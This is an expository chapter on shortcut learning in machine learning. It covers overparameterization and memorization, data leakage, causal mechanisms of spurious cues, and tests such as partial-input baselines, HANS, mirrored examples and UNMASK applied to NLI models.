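Making a network larger than it needs to be to fit its training data, called *overparameterization*, often improves its average accuracy on new data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that it could also reduce accuracy on the exceptions to a spurious correlation. They used CelebA, where the task was to tell blond from non-blond hair and few of the blond people were men, and Waterbirds, the collection described earlier in which most of the birds stand against their usual background. They divided each collection into four groups by label and cue, and gave the groups equal total weight in training. They then varied the size of the model and recorded the error in whichever group did worst.

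The narrowest network trained on CelebA misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. As the network grew, the training error fell to zero while the worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, a small model had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, and no model large enough to fit all the training data did better than 42.4%. Average error improved with size on both datasets, so a developer watching only the average would have chosen the larger models.

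Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how many examples a model must memorize under each rule. Suppose the best shape rule gets 10% of the cow and camel photographs wrong. To reach 100% training accuracy, a model that relies on shape has to memorize those 200 photographs, while one that relies on grass has to memorize only 100. If training favours the solution that requires less memorization, the model will rely on grass.

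They make this precise for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Each example also has many random noise features. The model can memorize an example by adding weight to that example's own noise pattern, with almost no effect on its other predictions. Among the solutions that fit the training data, training selects the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. For a model that uses the spurious feature, the smallest possible sum is at most *a* + *bm*, where *m* is the number of exceptions and *a* and *b* are constants. For a model that uses only the core feature, it is at least *cn*, where *n* is the total number of examples and *c* is another constant. When exceptions are rare enough, the spurious solution has the smaller sum. Collecting ten times as much data of the same kind multiplies both *m* and *n* by ten, so the spurious solution keeps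 its advantage.

The theorem assumes that exceptions make up at most about one example in 2,000, a far smaller share than in the cow and camel photographs. The simulations cover more ordinary proportions. With 3,000 examples, 10% of them exceptions, large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. Larger models no longer did worse when the researchers replaced the spurious features with noise or made the groups equal in size.

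This explanation suggests removing training data until the groups are equal in size. With 50 photographs from each of the four combinations of animal and background, a model that relied on grass would have to memorize 100 of the 200 photographs, compared with about 20 for a model that relied on shape. When Sagawa and colleagues cut CelebA down to equal groups, they kept 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than that of the small network trained on all the data, and the two networks had about the same average error.

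Balancing groups this way requires knowing which group each example belongs to. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) avoid this requirement in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They first train a model to pick up the spurious cue, then score how hard the rest of each picture is to learn. Training on a selected tenth of Waterbirds raised accuracy in the worst group by 11.33%.

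Bayat and colleagues later argued that spurious cues are so harmful because of memorization. In their simulation, a background feature agreed with the label in 90% of training examples and was easier to learn than the core feature. When the examples had no individual noise, the model learned the background first, but the exceptions still counted as errors, so continued training moved it to the core feature. When each example had its own noise, the model memorized the exceptions. Its training error reached zero, so training no longer moved it towards the core feature, and it failed on new exceptions.

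The remedy takes predictions for each example from models that were not trained on it, then changes the training objective to emphasize the examples those models get wrong. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA, though average accuracy fell somewhat. This is good evidence that the remedy works, but weaker evidence for the explanation behind it, because another method that simply gives more weight to badly predicted examples reached 90.4% on Waterbirds.

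A shortcut can do harm without memorization. Sagawa and colleagues found that without equal weighting of the groups, small models also did badly on the exceptions, even though they could not memorize them all. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that help separate the two effects. Its Waterbirds network correctly classified 97.3% of landbirds on land in training and 97.0% in testing. For landbirds on water, it scored 47.8% in training and 35.7% in testing. That 12-point drop on new pictures is what one would expect from memorization. But the gap of about 50 points between the two backgrounds was already present in training, so memorization cannot have been hiding most of the problem.

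You et al. also disabled up to three of the network's channels, which are groups of units that apply the same filter. This changed training accuracy by up to 12 points on the exceptions, but by no more than about 2 points on the other pictures. The result suggests that a small part of the network stored many of the exceptions it got right.

### Data leakage

*Data leakage*, in its narrow sense, occurs when information about the test data reaches the model during training. The test then overstates how well the model will do on new examples. If a fifth of the test photographs were copies of training photographs, the lookup table would get all the copies right and half of the rest, and its score would rise from 50% to 60%. Removing the copies would bring its score back to 50%, but the grass rule would still score 95% because it does not depend on them.

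Inexact copies of training examples in the test set can inflate accuracy. This has happened in brain imaging when researchers put different slices of one patient's scan in both sets. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reviews 30 studies of programs that sort photographs of rubbish, and finds that none kept all the photographs of each object together in either the training set or the test set. The effect of leakage depends on its type. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) covers 2,047 datasets and reports effects on AUC ranging from under 0.005 to more than 0.07. The effects were largest when models could memorize duplicated examples.

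Some researchers use "leakage" more broadly. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reports of leakage affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. Their eight types include duplicates, but also features that a model should not have had and test sets that do not represent the population a paper makes claims about. They count the pneumonia models that failed at other hospitals as leakage of this last type. Under the narrower definition, those models relied on a shortcut rather than leakage, because the hospital cue would have raised their scores even if the training and test scans had been completely separate.

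Verma's news articles have two faults, both of which Verma calls leakage. Without a check for duplicates, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared in the training set, which is leakage in the narrow sense. The news agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones, which is a shortcut opportunity. Removing the duplicates and the name lowered F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, because the difference in house style remained.

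Predicting high blood pressure from a patient's medicines is harder to classify, because it can involve both a shortcut and leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study whose inputs included drugs for high blood pressure. Even if the training and test patients are entirely separate, so that no test information reaches training, the drugs will predict the diagnosis just as well in an i.i.d. test. Relying on them is a shortcut because the model fails on patients whom no doctor has yet diagnosed. It is also leakage, because the drugs are in the record as a result of the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict.

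People may disagree about such cases even when they can see the data. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of UK employment tribunals, reviewers judged whether phrases in the case descriptions gave away the outcome, and reached only 73% agreement. For the blood-pressure model, at least, a practical test is to remove everything a doctor would not know at the time of the prediction and measure the accuracy again.

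## Where shortcuts come from and the kinds there are

Researchers sort shortcuts by their origin, their causal mechanism, the step of data collection that introduced them, and their relation to the task. The link between high blood pressure and the drugs that treat it would appear in almost any set of medical records, but the link between pneumonia and the hospital an X-ray came from depends on which hospitals supplied the images.

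### In the world or only in the sample

Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, so the background would correlate with the label even in a random sample of the world's birds. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such a correlation *world-induced*. A *sampling-induced* correlation comes only from how someone collected the data, as when every photograph of a waterbird has a photographer's signature and no photograph of a landbird does.

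The watermarked horses are a real case from PASCAL VOC, a collection of 9,963 photographs in which about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in one corner. The photographs came from an automatic search of Flickr, where horse pictures often carried a watermark, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the contestants noticed for many years. By changing the pictures, Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that their classifier used the tag. The classifier no longer recognised a horse after they cut the tag out of the picture, and its answer changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari.

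Sorting shortcuts by origin helps a developer decide whether more careful sampling would solve the problem. Collecting horse pictures from several websites would probably have weakened the link with the tag. Careful sampling won't separate ducks from ponds, because they occur together in nature, so the developer has to deliberately depart from the natural proportions or change how the model trains. A rule based on water is also harder to catch than one based on the tag, because it works on most bird photographs and fails only on unusual ones, while the tag rule fails on almost any other collection.

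However, the distinction can only be drawn after someone chooses the population the model is meant for. If that population is Flickr photographs, the link between horses and watermarks is a real feature of it. *Navigating Shortcuts* defines both terms by comparison with a true distribution, which it acknowledges nobody has in practice.

Most sampling-induced correlations are accidental, often caused by careless web scraping. Others are deliberate. Attackers plant them as backdoors, companies use them as watermarks to show that they own a model, and researchers build them into datasets to test remedies. Ye and colleagues also list random sampling noise as a source, though correlations from noise fade as a dataset grows.

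Waterbirds, the standard test collection, is deliberate. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, took photographs of birds from one collection and placed the birds on backgrounds from another. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the numbers in each group:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds, training | 3,498 | 184 |
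| Waterbirds, training | 56 | 1,057 |
| Landbirds, test | 2,255 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds, test | 642 | 642 |

In the Waterbirds dataset, the rule "answer waterbird if the background is water" gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures right, or 95%, but only half of the test pictures. A standard network averaged 97.3% on new pictures with the same mix of backgrounds as the training set, and 60.0% in its worst group. Because the makers set every background, they know exactly what the cue is and which pictures lack it. That makes Waterbirds good for comparing remedies, but the makers also chose the 95%, so it doesn't measure how often real photographs show waterbirds on land.

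### Three causal mechanisms

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) instead examines what causes the cue and the label to occur together. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work and compares three mechanisms, which can be drawn with arrows from causes to effects.

A **label-generated cue** is one that the label causes. For example, a collapsed lung leads a doctor to insert a chest drain. Suppose 90% of patients with the condition have a drain and 10% of other patients do. If half of all patients have the condition, a patient with a drain has a 90% chance of having it. If only 100 in 1,000 have it, 90 of them will have drains, but so will 90 of the other 900, so the chance falls to 50%. The cue becomes much weaker evidence even though the doctors' behaviour hasn't changed.

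**Confounding** occurs when a hidden variable influences both the label and the cue (label ← hidden variable → cue). Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting whether readers will vote a product review helpful. Book reviewers may be more cheerful than clothing reviewers, and book reviews may also get more helpful votes. Cheerful wording then predicts votes because both depend on the type of product. Suppose each variable has two values, the hidden variable matches the label 90% of the time, and the cue matches the hidden variable 90% of the time, with independent mismatches. The cue agrees with the label when both matches hold (0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases) or when both fail and cancel out (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), for a total of 82%.

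**Selection** (label → inclusion in the data ← cue) can make a cue predict the label even if neither affects the other and they have no common cause. A dataset might include only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, then genre will predict the score within the dataset. As a numerical example, suppose two independent yes-or-no variables agree in 500 of 1,000 examples. If a dataset keeps all 500 of those but only a quarter of the 500 that disagree, which is 125, the variables will agree in 500 of its 625 examples, or 80%.

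The percentages alone are not enough to identify the mechanism. Selection could also produce the 95% match in Waterbirds, if someone started with backgrounds independent of the birds and kept every matched picture but only one in 19 of the mismatched ones. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that observed data can be used to distinguish the mechanisms under special conditions but not in general, so someone usually has to know how the data came about.

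That knowledge matters because the mechanism determines how a good model's predictions should relate to the cue. A model that ignores chest drains and diagnoses every patient correctly will still predict pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) more often for patients with drains, because more of them have the condition. Penalizing that difference would push the model towards wrong answers. The penalty should compare only patients with the same diagnosis, so that among those with pneumothorax, for example, the output does not vary with the drain.

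The same penalty would be wrong for the product reviews. A gloomy coat review that still won many votes was probably informative, while a cheerful book review may have won them without much merit. Among reviews with many votes, the gloomy ones will therefore tend to be better, and a good model should rate them higher. The penalty should instead compare all cheerful reviews with all gloomy ones, regardless of votes.

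Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on Amazon reviews. In one task, the model had to predict from a review's text whether the product was clothing, without relying on whether the reviewer liked it. Because the category influences the text, the suitable penalty is the one applied within each label. That penalty made the predictions more stable when the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives, while the penalty applied across all reviews made them less stable than no penalty.

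Kaur and colleagues prove a general version of this result: a method that always enforces the same independence requirement will fail on some dataset. They also built images of handwritten digits in which colour was correlated with the label and rotation was not. Existing methods scored below 50%, worse than guessing, while a method that chose a suitable requirement for each attribute scored 54.1%. Because that is only slightly better than chance, the proof supports their position more strongly than the experiment does.

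Grunenwald and colleagues seem at first to find the opposite. They tested *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which trains a model on several sets of data and penalises it if different sets call for different final classifiers. A cue that is more reliable in one set than in another incurs the penalty. They planted cues in three text collections by each of the three mechanisms, with different strengths in two training sets, and reversed the cues in the final test. These are the accuracies for predicting whether a book review is helpful, where guessing would score 50%:

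| Mechanism | Ordinary training, same source | Ordinary training, cue reversed | IRM, same source | IRM, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 81.4% | 11.7% | 75.8% | 67.2% |
| Confounding | 86.9% | 50.1% | 83.3% | 63.8% |
| Selection | 84.3% | 54.4% | 78.8% | 72.1% |

IRM did better than ordinary training on reversed cues in all nine combinations of collection and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. But the researchers had arranged the conditions it needs by keeping the classes equally common and, in the confounding tests, varying only the link between the hidden variable and the cue. They report that IRM systematically fails when the link between the hidden variable and the label varies instead, so a developer who wants to use it still needs to know something about the mechanism.

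### Which step of collection let the cue in

Causal diagrams are of limited help to someone who is about to gather photographs. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, offer a more practical list. They had trained a program to tell which dataset an image came from, and proposed four reasons why collections meant to show the same visual world differ:

- *Selection bias*: a collection favours certain kinds of image, such as street scenes or whatever a keyword search returns.
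- *Capture bias*: photographers frame objects in similar ways. In an image search for "mug", almost all the handles pointed right.
- *Label bias*: people draw the boundaries of categories differently, so one labeller writes "grass" where another writes "lawn".
- *Negative-set bias*: the pictures that do *not* show the object fail to represent the rest of the world.

Negative-set bias is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of boats, all on water, and 900 pictures of streets and kitchens. The rule "answer boat if there is water" is correct for every picture. It would still be correct for every picture if the developer added 1,000 more boats on water, but adding 300 pictures of empty lakes and rivers would produce 300 errors. The correlation between boats and water comes from the world, but the developer can weaken the shortcut without finding pictures of boats on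 land.

Torralba and Efros measured the effect of the negative set, though not for the boat example. They trained car detectors on six datasets, then replaced the negative test pictures with a mixture from all six. Average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards ranking true cars above everything else, fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 for LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 for PASCAL VOC. It rose from 60.5 to 65.2 for ImageNet, which they attribute to the variety of its negative pictures. The falls show that detectors mistook unfamiliar things for cars, but they don't show which cues misled the detectors.

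The list is useful because most of the biases on it suggest a repair. Torralba and Efros recommend countering selection bias by using search engines from several countries, or by starting from a large unlabelled collection and paying people to label it. They suggest countering capture bias by flipping pictures left to right, which turns the mug handles round but also reverses any writing. A developer can counter negative-set bias by borrowing negatives from other datasets or by searching for pictures that existing programs get wrong, though the second method biases the dataset against those programs. They offer no remedy for label bias.

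### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Collecting better data helps less when the task requires the feature. Joshi and colleagues distinguish such features, which are necessary but not sufficient, from irrelevant ones. The word "not" in the contradiction task is an example of the first kind, and a director's name in a film review is an example of the second.

The two kinds call for different tests. To check for reliance on a director's name, one can replace it with another name and see whether the output changes. Replacing "not" with "also" should change the output, so the same test cannot detect reliance on "not" as a shortcut. That requires examples that share the feature but have different labels, and these inevitably differ in other ways. Joshi and colleagues demonstrate the difficulty with *lexical overlap*, the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first.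 High overlap often means that the second sentence follows from the first, but not always. The language model RoBERTa-large was right on 93.6% of exceptions taken from ordinary data, but on 56.2% of exceptions written as a test. The test sentences also required an understanding of grammar that was rare in training, so the lower score does not measure only reliance on overlap.

Training remedies differ as well. A common one is to *balance* the data by discarding examples until each label is equally frequent with and without the feature. Joshi and colleagues did this for overlap and for a pair of exclamation marks added as an irrelevant cue. They then trained models on one group, either with or without the feature, and tested them on the other. The exclamation marks made little difference, but models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap did not predict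 the label in their training data. The two overlap groups require different knowledge, such as vocabulary to recognise that "the whole week" means "the entire week" and geography to infer that someone in northern Canada is somewhere cold. Balancing removes a misleading correlation, but the model also needs enough examples of the rarer combinations to learn them.

A developer also should not expect a necessary feature to disappear from a repaired model's internal representation. For example, a model has to represent the "not" in "not good" to interpret the phrase correctly. After balancing, the exclamation marks became much harder to detect in RoBERTa's internal representation, while overlap remained as easy to detect as before.

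### Cases that fit two categories, and cases that fit none

Negation is hard to classify because its correlation with the label "contradiction" has two sources. "Not" changes what a sentence means, and the people paid to write contradictions for training data often just negated the sentence they were given, a habit that researchers call an annotation artifact. A remedy should remove the effect of the habit and keep the effect of meaning, but both involve the same word. The classification also depends on whether the input features are letters, words or phrases, which *Informativeness and Invariance* points out is a property of the model and not of the dataset. The word "not" alone doesn't make a review negative, but "not good", counted as one feature, comes much closer.

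Waterbirds fits two categories whether shortcuts are sorted by origin or by mechanism. The correlation between bird and background exists in nature, and the makers of the dataset also built it in deliberately. *Navigating Shortcuts* treats the natural case as confounding, in which a bird's appearance and abilities determine both where it lives and whether people call it a waterbird. In the dataset, however, the makers chose backgrounds to match the labels, so the cue is label-generated. A penalty that works on the constructed images may therefore not work on photographs taken outdoors.

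Some shortcuts involve none of the three mechanisms. *Navigating Shortcuts* describes a chain in which A causes B and B causes C. A model can predict C from A without any confounder or selection, but it will fail when something else sets C directly.

Shortcuts can also arise after the data has been collected. Lapuschkin and colleagues fine-tuned a neural network that accepted only square pictures, so they had to fill in the edges of the others. For aeroplanes the filled-in border was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to use it. Changing how the edges were filled strongly affected its output. This cue came from image preparation rather than from the world or the sampling, and Torralba and Efros's list does not include that source.

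All four schemes classify cues rather than models, so we cannot use them to predict which cue a model will rely on. For example, the network that relied on the blue borders had not used the watermark on the horses.

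## Detecting shortcuts in language models

Researchers have to test a trained model to find out which cue it relies on. They developed many of these tests on text, especially on *natural language inference* (NLI). In this task, a model reads two sentences, a *premise* (such as "Two dogs are running through a field") and a *hypothesis*. It should answer *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either. Most of the models in the classic experiments, including BERT and RoBERTa, date from 2016 to 2019. Researchers still use the tests, although those models' scores are out of date.

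### Leaving out part of the input

The Stanford NLI dataset (SNLI) has about 570,000 pairs of sentences. Paid online workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. A later dataset, MultiNLI, used premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources. Nobody should be able to label a hypothesis reliably without its premise. A *partial-input test* checks this by training a model on the hypotheses alone.

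In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test hypotheses correctly, compared with a baseline of 34.3% from always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with a baseline of about 35%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. It beat the baseline on six of them and scored 69.0% on SNLI.

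The classifiers succeeded because the workers wrote each type of hypothesis in predictable ways. An easy way to contradict a caption is to write that nobody is there or that the person is asleep. In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, all 52 with the word "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 with "sleeping". "Cat" also indicated a contradiction, probably because so many of the captions describe dogs. To write an entailed sentence, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" for "dog" or "instrument" for "guitar". For a neutral sentence, they added something the caption left open, such as a purpose or the word "tall", so neutral hypotheses also tended to be longer. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their sample answers for the caption about two running dogs were "There are animals outdoors" (entailed),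 "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). These patterns are annotation artifacts, as is the habit of contradicting a sentence by negating it.

Researchers in other fields have borrowed the test. Some have given speech systems only the silences in a recording, and others have given drug-binding models only the drug molecule, without its target protein.

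A model can score well without the premise by using general knowledge rather than artifacts. In one dataset that Poliak and colleagues tested, many hypotheses stated that something was sentient, and the network correctly classified "experts" as sentient and "the campaign" as not. It scored 86.6% on that dataset, above the best published result for models that also had the premise. The dataset was a poor test of inference, even though the network had not relied on quirks in the workers' writing.

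### What a partial-input score can show

These classifiers never had the premise, so their scores show that the data makes a shortcut available, but not that a model trained on both sentences uses it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had mislabelled. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The difference in accuracy suggests this, but examples with unusual wording for their label may also be difficult for other reasons. The score of 72.7% shows that the model was using the premise much of the time, because the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard examples by definition.

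A more direct test keeps the hypothesis and changes the premise. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) starts with SNLI examples that a model given only the hypothesis, or one that ignored word order, had labelled correctly. It rewrites each premise so that the right label changes. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise about a green field, but follows from one in which an ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would keep giving the old label and get nearly all of the rewritten examples wrong.

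RoBERTa, trained on both sentences of each pair, got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but cannot prove it. Their data support this except when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. Accuracy was then only 42%, although they describe it as consistently above 70%.

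Editing premises by hand is slow, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* by replacing each premise with one from a randomly chosen example. Two unrelated sentences are almost always neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. The proportion of answers that change measures how attentive the model is to the premise. Across ten datasets and four tasks, they found that whether models relied on only part of the input depended mainly on the data. This conclusion is more cautious than Srikanth and Rudinger's and rests on many more models. But the test only detects models that ignore the premise altogether. A model that merely checked whether the two sentences shared words would pass, because a random premise usually shares few words with the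 hypothesis.

A low partial-input score can also mislead. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes a version of SNLI with one code word added to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Each code word was compatible with all three labels, but the two together determined the label. A model given only one of the sentences could learn nothing from the code words, while a model given both could score 100% without understanding either sentence.

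The real data contained a similar pattern. BERT scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. With that one word, it solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had failed. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". The word helps predict a contradiction because children facing cameras in photo captions tend to be smiling, although a camera does not itself contradict a crying boy.

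### Challenge sets

A *challenge set* is a collection of examples written so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models used three rules, and wrote sentences on which each one fails:

- *Lexical overlap*: a premise entails any sentence made from its words. The rule wrongly infers "The lawyer visited the doctors" from "The doctors visited the lawyer".
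- *Subsequence*: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. The rule wrongly infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
- *Constituent*: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. The rule wrongly infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

These rules work well on ordinary data. The MultiNLI training set has 2,158 examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. The HANS challenge set has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the rules give the right answer for half of them. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. All four almost always answered correctly when the rules were right. When the rules were wrong, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 84% on ordinary MultiNLI examples and 0% on HANS pairs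 that swapped the subject and object.

A model can fail a challenge set because the sentences are hard, as Joshi and colleagues argued about test sentences with grammar that was rare in training. McCoy and colleagues had partly guarded against this by choosing verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in the training data. They also tested online workers, who averaged 76%, so HANS is not easy. But the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%). The models' errors were nearly all in one of these two categories, as one would expect if the models were following the suspected rules rather than generally confused.

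Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%, allowed most of the models to do very well on HANS. They evidently could learn the grammar, but the original training data had rarely required it. Some of the improvement came from another shortcut, however. When the researchers left out passive sentences that entailed their hypotheses but kept those that did not, BERT scored 0% on the missing kind. It had probably learned that a passive premise never entails anything.

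### Mirroring the cue

Challenge sets add examples that break a cue, but in a few tasks researchers can instead cancel the cue across the whole test set. Niven and Kao (2019) did this in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* for a task in which a model chooses the assumption that links a reason to a claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

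BERT's best run scored 77% at choosing which of two assumptions connects a reason to a claim, only three points below the average for untrained people. This was suspicious because the task requires knowledge that nobody had supplied, such as how a redirect relates to a monopoly. Niven and Kao noticed that the right assumption often contained the word "not". In 64% of examples, exactly one of the two assumptions contained it, and choosing that one was right 61% of the time. BERT scored up to 71% when trained on the assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason.

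Niven and Kao then added a copy of each test example with the claim negated. When the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the other assumption is the right one. Each assumption is now right once and wrong once, so a model that ignores the claim when choosing between them scores exactly 50%. BERT's median score on the expanded test was 50.5%, and its best was 53.3%.

They conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The evidence is good for this model and dataset, though there were only 1,210 training examples, and BERT failed to train at all in 5 of 20 runs. When they also trained BERT on mirrored examples, it did better than chance again. They attribute this to cues that combine words from the claim and the assumption, a kind of cue Feng and colleagues had warned about.

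Mirroring is possible only when negating one part of an example reverses its label. Deleting examples whose wording reveals the label applies more widely, but it can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed examples, making it a sign of those labels.

### Explanation methods

All of these tests require someone to suspect a cue first. *Explanation methods* are meant to reveal cues that nobody has thought of. The most common kind produces a heatmap, like the saliency map that exposed the bubbles in the insect photographs, and can score words as well as pixels. Others search for the smallest change to an input that would alter the output, or for training examples that strongly influenced the output.

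In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods on image models that they had trained to rely on a planted cue. The methods were ineffective when the user did not already know the cue, especially if it was hard to point to, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes highlighted a cue that the model was not using. A heatmap that highlights bubbles in a photo of an insect helps reveal a shortcut because viewers can see that the bubbles aren't part of the insect. In text, a heatmap that highlights "not" is hard to interpret, because a model that relies on the sentence's meaning also has to use that word.

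One response is to examine many heatmaps at once. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect each group for an odd strategy. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used it on image classifiers while comparing methods for correcting shortcuts. Many of these methods require labels showing which training examples are exceptions to the cue, and labelling them by hand is often infeasible. SpRAy was meant to find the exceptions automatically, but it worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions were very rare. Exceptions are rare when the cue is strong, which is when a developer would most want the tool. Delzer and Bender also found that choosing between corrected models became unreliable with so few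 exceptions in the validation data.

### Editing one cue at a time

An *intervention test* changes a suspected cue in the input, holds the rest as fixed as possible, and measures how the output changes. Pfungst did this when he stayed bent over until the horse had tapped too many times. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search for cues and the intervention. Their procedure, which they published in August 2026, works as follows:

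1. A language model looks at training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation word".
2. The program runs the code on the training data. It keeps patterns that are associated with a label both in one part of the data and in a separate part.
3. It checks whether the classifier gives that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
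4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a different language model checks the meaning.
5. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by enough, and reliably, the cue counts as one that the classifier uses.

On MultiNLI, the first step produced 625 candidates, which later steps reduced to ten. The intervention confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Word overlap had the largest effects. For example, rewriting pairs that shared more than two words lowered the probability of "entailment" by an average of 15 points. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points. Three other patterns involving words such as "no" and "never" affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both had the same training data.

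The pattern with the strongest statistical link to its label paired a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. The test did not confirm that either model used it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model need not use a strong correlation in its data. They are right about that, but this case is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern still moved the probability by an average of 7.4 points, and only 1% of contradictions contained it, so there may have been too few examples to establish an effect.

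Their results also show that an intervention can detect reliance on a shortcut that a good score on a challenge set could easily hide. A model that always followed McCoy's rules would score 50% on HANS. BERT scored about 52% after ordinary training, and RoBERTa scored 74%, so RoBERTa did not always follow the rules. But removing word overlap still changed RoBERTa's predictions, so it seems to have relied partly on overlap, along with other evidence.

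This test is limited because nobody can edit a sentence in only one respect. Removing the overlap between "The artist slept soundly" and "The artist slept" requires a paraphrase, which is harder to match with the original even for a model that does not rely on overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their edits cannot hold everything else fixed. When an example contained several suspected cues, they usually removed them all at once, so the measured effect is an upper bound for each cue. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 still had the right label. The procedure also cannot find cues that are hard to write as code, such as topic or style.

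### Whether every telltale word is spurious

UNMASK can measure whether a classifier uses a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the classifier should use it. For example, UNMASK listed the presence of words such as "idiot" and "stupid" as a spurious pattern for detecting toxic comments. Insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so a detector that responds to them is at least partly detecting toxicity.

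In 2021, Gardner and colleagues argued that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because context can always change what the word contributes. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable reviews, but "amazing that anyone finished it" is not praise. Based on this claim, researchers can test a dataset without using a model or guessing in advance which words are shortcuts. They count how often each word occurs with each label and flag any word whose counts are more uneven than chance would explain.

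Eisenstein replied in 2022 that a word's correlation with the label is a poor guide to whether changing the word would change the label. Using a small artificial grammar, he showed that a word can be correlated with the label without affecting it. He also showed that an uncorrelated word can affect the label. For example, if a collection of reviews contains "not good" and "not bad" equally often, "not" has no correlation with the verdict, but deleting it reverses the verdict every time. Since almost every word in real text has some correlation with the label, Eisenstein concluded that people need knowledge of the task to identify the correlations that could make a model unreliable.

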